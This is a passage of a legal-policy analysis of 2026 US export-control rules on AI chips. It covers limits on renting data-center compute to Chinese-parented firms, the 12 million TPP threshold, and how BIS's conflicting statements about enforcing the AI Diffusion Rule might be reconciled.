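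BIS wrote that data centers, foundries and chip exporters have to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers to comply with the rule's new control on data centers. This includes checking whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau owns or controls the customer, either directly or through other companies. A seller that has to check this anyway will find it harder to claim that it had no reason to know about a Chinese parent.

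### Renting computing power

US law had long allowed Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in data centers that someone else owned. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the policy to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, a view it confirmed in 2014. BIS did not consider anything exported, because the chips stay where they are and the customer receives only the results of its calculations.

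Wiley notes that the new rule does not fully reverse that position. BIS placed a condition on selling the chips instead of treating rented computing time as an export. Under the new section 744.24, a seller needs a license if it has "knowledge" that the chips will be used in a data center that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau. BIS reviews license applications case by case.

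"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. A B200 has a TPP of 36,000, so the limit comes to about 333 of them:

- 41 eight-chip servers: 41 × 8 × 36,000 = **11.8 million**, below the limit
- 42 eight-chip servers: 42 × 8 × 36,000 = **12.1 million**, above the limit

The roughly 2,300 Blackwell chips INF Tech had access to in Indonesia would have been about seven times the limit. To stop companies from spreading the work across several sites, BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers," which are networked to share resources and work as a unit.

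The control can also apply long after a sale. If a data center operator in Osaka buys 500 B200s for Japanese customers and a year later decides to rent them all to a company in Shenzhen, the change of use can count as an in-country transfer, and the operator then needs a license. Morrison Foerster notes that this holds even if the current owner was not party to the original sale. A reexporter who knows of such a use also cannot rely on the EAR's *de minimis* provisions, which normally exempt foreign-made products with only a small share of controlled American content.

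Data centers that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days from November 19, 2026, to get a license. If they continue without one after February 17, 2027, they will "face future export restrictions." This deadline is more urgent for them than the permission BIS gave in May, because they may be allowed to keep their servers but not to go on renting them to the same customers. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS made "significant but contestable" assertions in the rule about the legal status of older data centers that had given Chinese companies remote access. Operators who relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions could object that they lacked fair notice, as could sellers who relied on the May 2025 announcement.

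The license requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems," such as those that choose which products or videos to show a customer. BIS considers them less of a security threat. The exclusion could be valuable to companies like ByteDance and Alibaba, but it will be hard to enforce. The same chips can run a recommender system during the day and train a language model at night, and the owner of the data center may not be able to tell which one they are running.

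BIS therefore treats renting more leniently than buying. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Tokyo needs a license to buy a single Blackwell server, even for a shopping app, but it can rent more than 300 Blackwell chips from a Japanese data center for almost any commercial purpose, or even more for a recommender system, without triggering the new control.

Moolenaar also praised this rule, saying in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that it showed the United States was serious about loopholes China had been exploiting "for years." The committee's announcement was about remote access, which BIS had knowingly left uncontrolled, not sales to Chinese subsidiaries. The "loophole" reported closed in June 2026 is therefore different from the one reported closed in November.

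### A rule that "has never been enforced"

In the November rule, BIS said that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced." That is hard to reconcile with the May guidance, which relied on a paragraph the AI Diffusion Rule had created.

In saying that the rule had never been enforced, BIS plainly meant that exporters did not have to obey it. The statements can be reconciled if "enforced" means only that BIS had never penalized anyone for violating the rule. That may well be true, but under that reading exporters could still have had to obey it.

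"The AI Diffusion Rule" more plausibly means the new worldwide licensing system, which never operated, than the older requirements that the rule had rewritten. On this reading, BIS enforced the older requirements and cited the new paragraph only because it now contained them.

The two documents may also have had different authors. Officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council who wrote the November rule would naturally have seen the AI Diffusion Rule as the worldwide system that the administration had rejected. Whoever wrote the May guidance needed a provision that required a license for .a items, and section 742.6 was the only general one available. If so, the conflict comes from loose wording rather than a change of position.

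This is the best reconciliation, but under it BIS cannot easily claim that the AI Diffusion Rule was never enforced while also using the stricter liability that the rule introduced.

Rescinding a requirement does not normally excuse violations that occurred while it was in force, so the November rule did not make sales from the disputed gap legal. But a server company accused of violating section 742.6 in 2025 could quote BIS's statement, in the November rule's preamble, that the rule behind that section was never enforced. BIS would point to the May guidance and to its remark in the same preamble that Chinese-headquartered companies need a license "at present." That remark would help BIS less than it seems to, because "at present" refers to November 2026, not 2025.

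### Whether the gap could recur

The same gap is unlikely to recur in Malaysia or Singapore, because two controls would have to fail. Even if BIS stopped enforcing the headquarters requirement, a seller would still need a license to ship Blackwell servers to a Chinese subsidiary there, because the license requirement also applies to the destination country.

A company with its own headquarters in California and a parent in China may be an exception. As BIS summarized it, the exemption from the five-country requirement covers companies headquartered in the United States as well as those with an American ultimate parent, so such a company could qualify through its headquarters. Unless the detailed conditions exclude it, only the headquarters requirement would apply if it wanted a few dozen servers for a data center in Malaysia.

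In countries such as Japan, the headquarters requirement is again the main obstacle for a Chinese subsidiary. The control on data centers is a partial backup. It appears to cover a subsidiary's own data center, since that too would provide computing power to a company with a Chinese parent. If the headquarters requirement lapsed, the data center control would therefore still apply to a subsidiary that wanted thousands of chips, provided that the seller had "knowledge," but not to one that wanted 40 servers.

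The confusion of May 2025 would be less likely to return if the old and new requirements were in separate sections, although no wording in the regulations can stop BIS from announcing that it will not enforce part of them. If the headquarters requirement is back in section 744.23, BIS could drop the five-country requirement, perhaps as part of a trade deal with Malaysia, without affecting the rule for Chinese subsidiaries. If both requirements are now in section 742.6, a carelessly worded press release about that section could cause the same confusion again.
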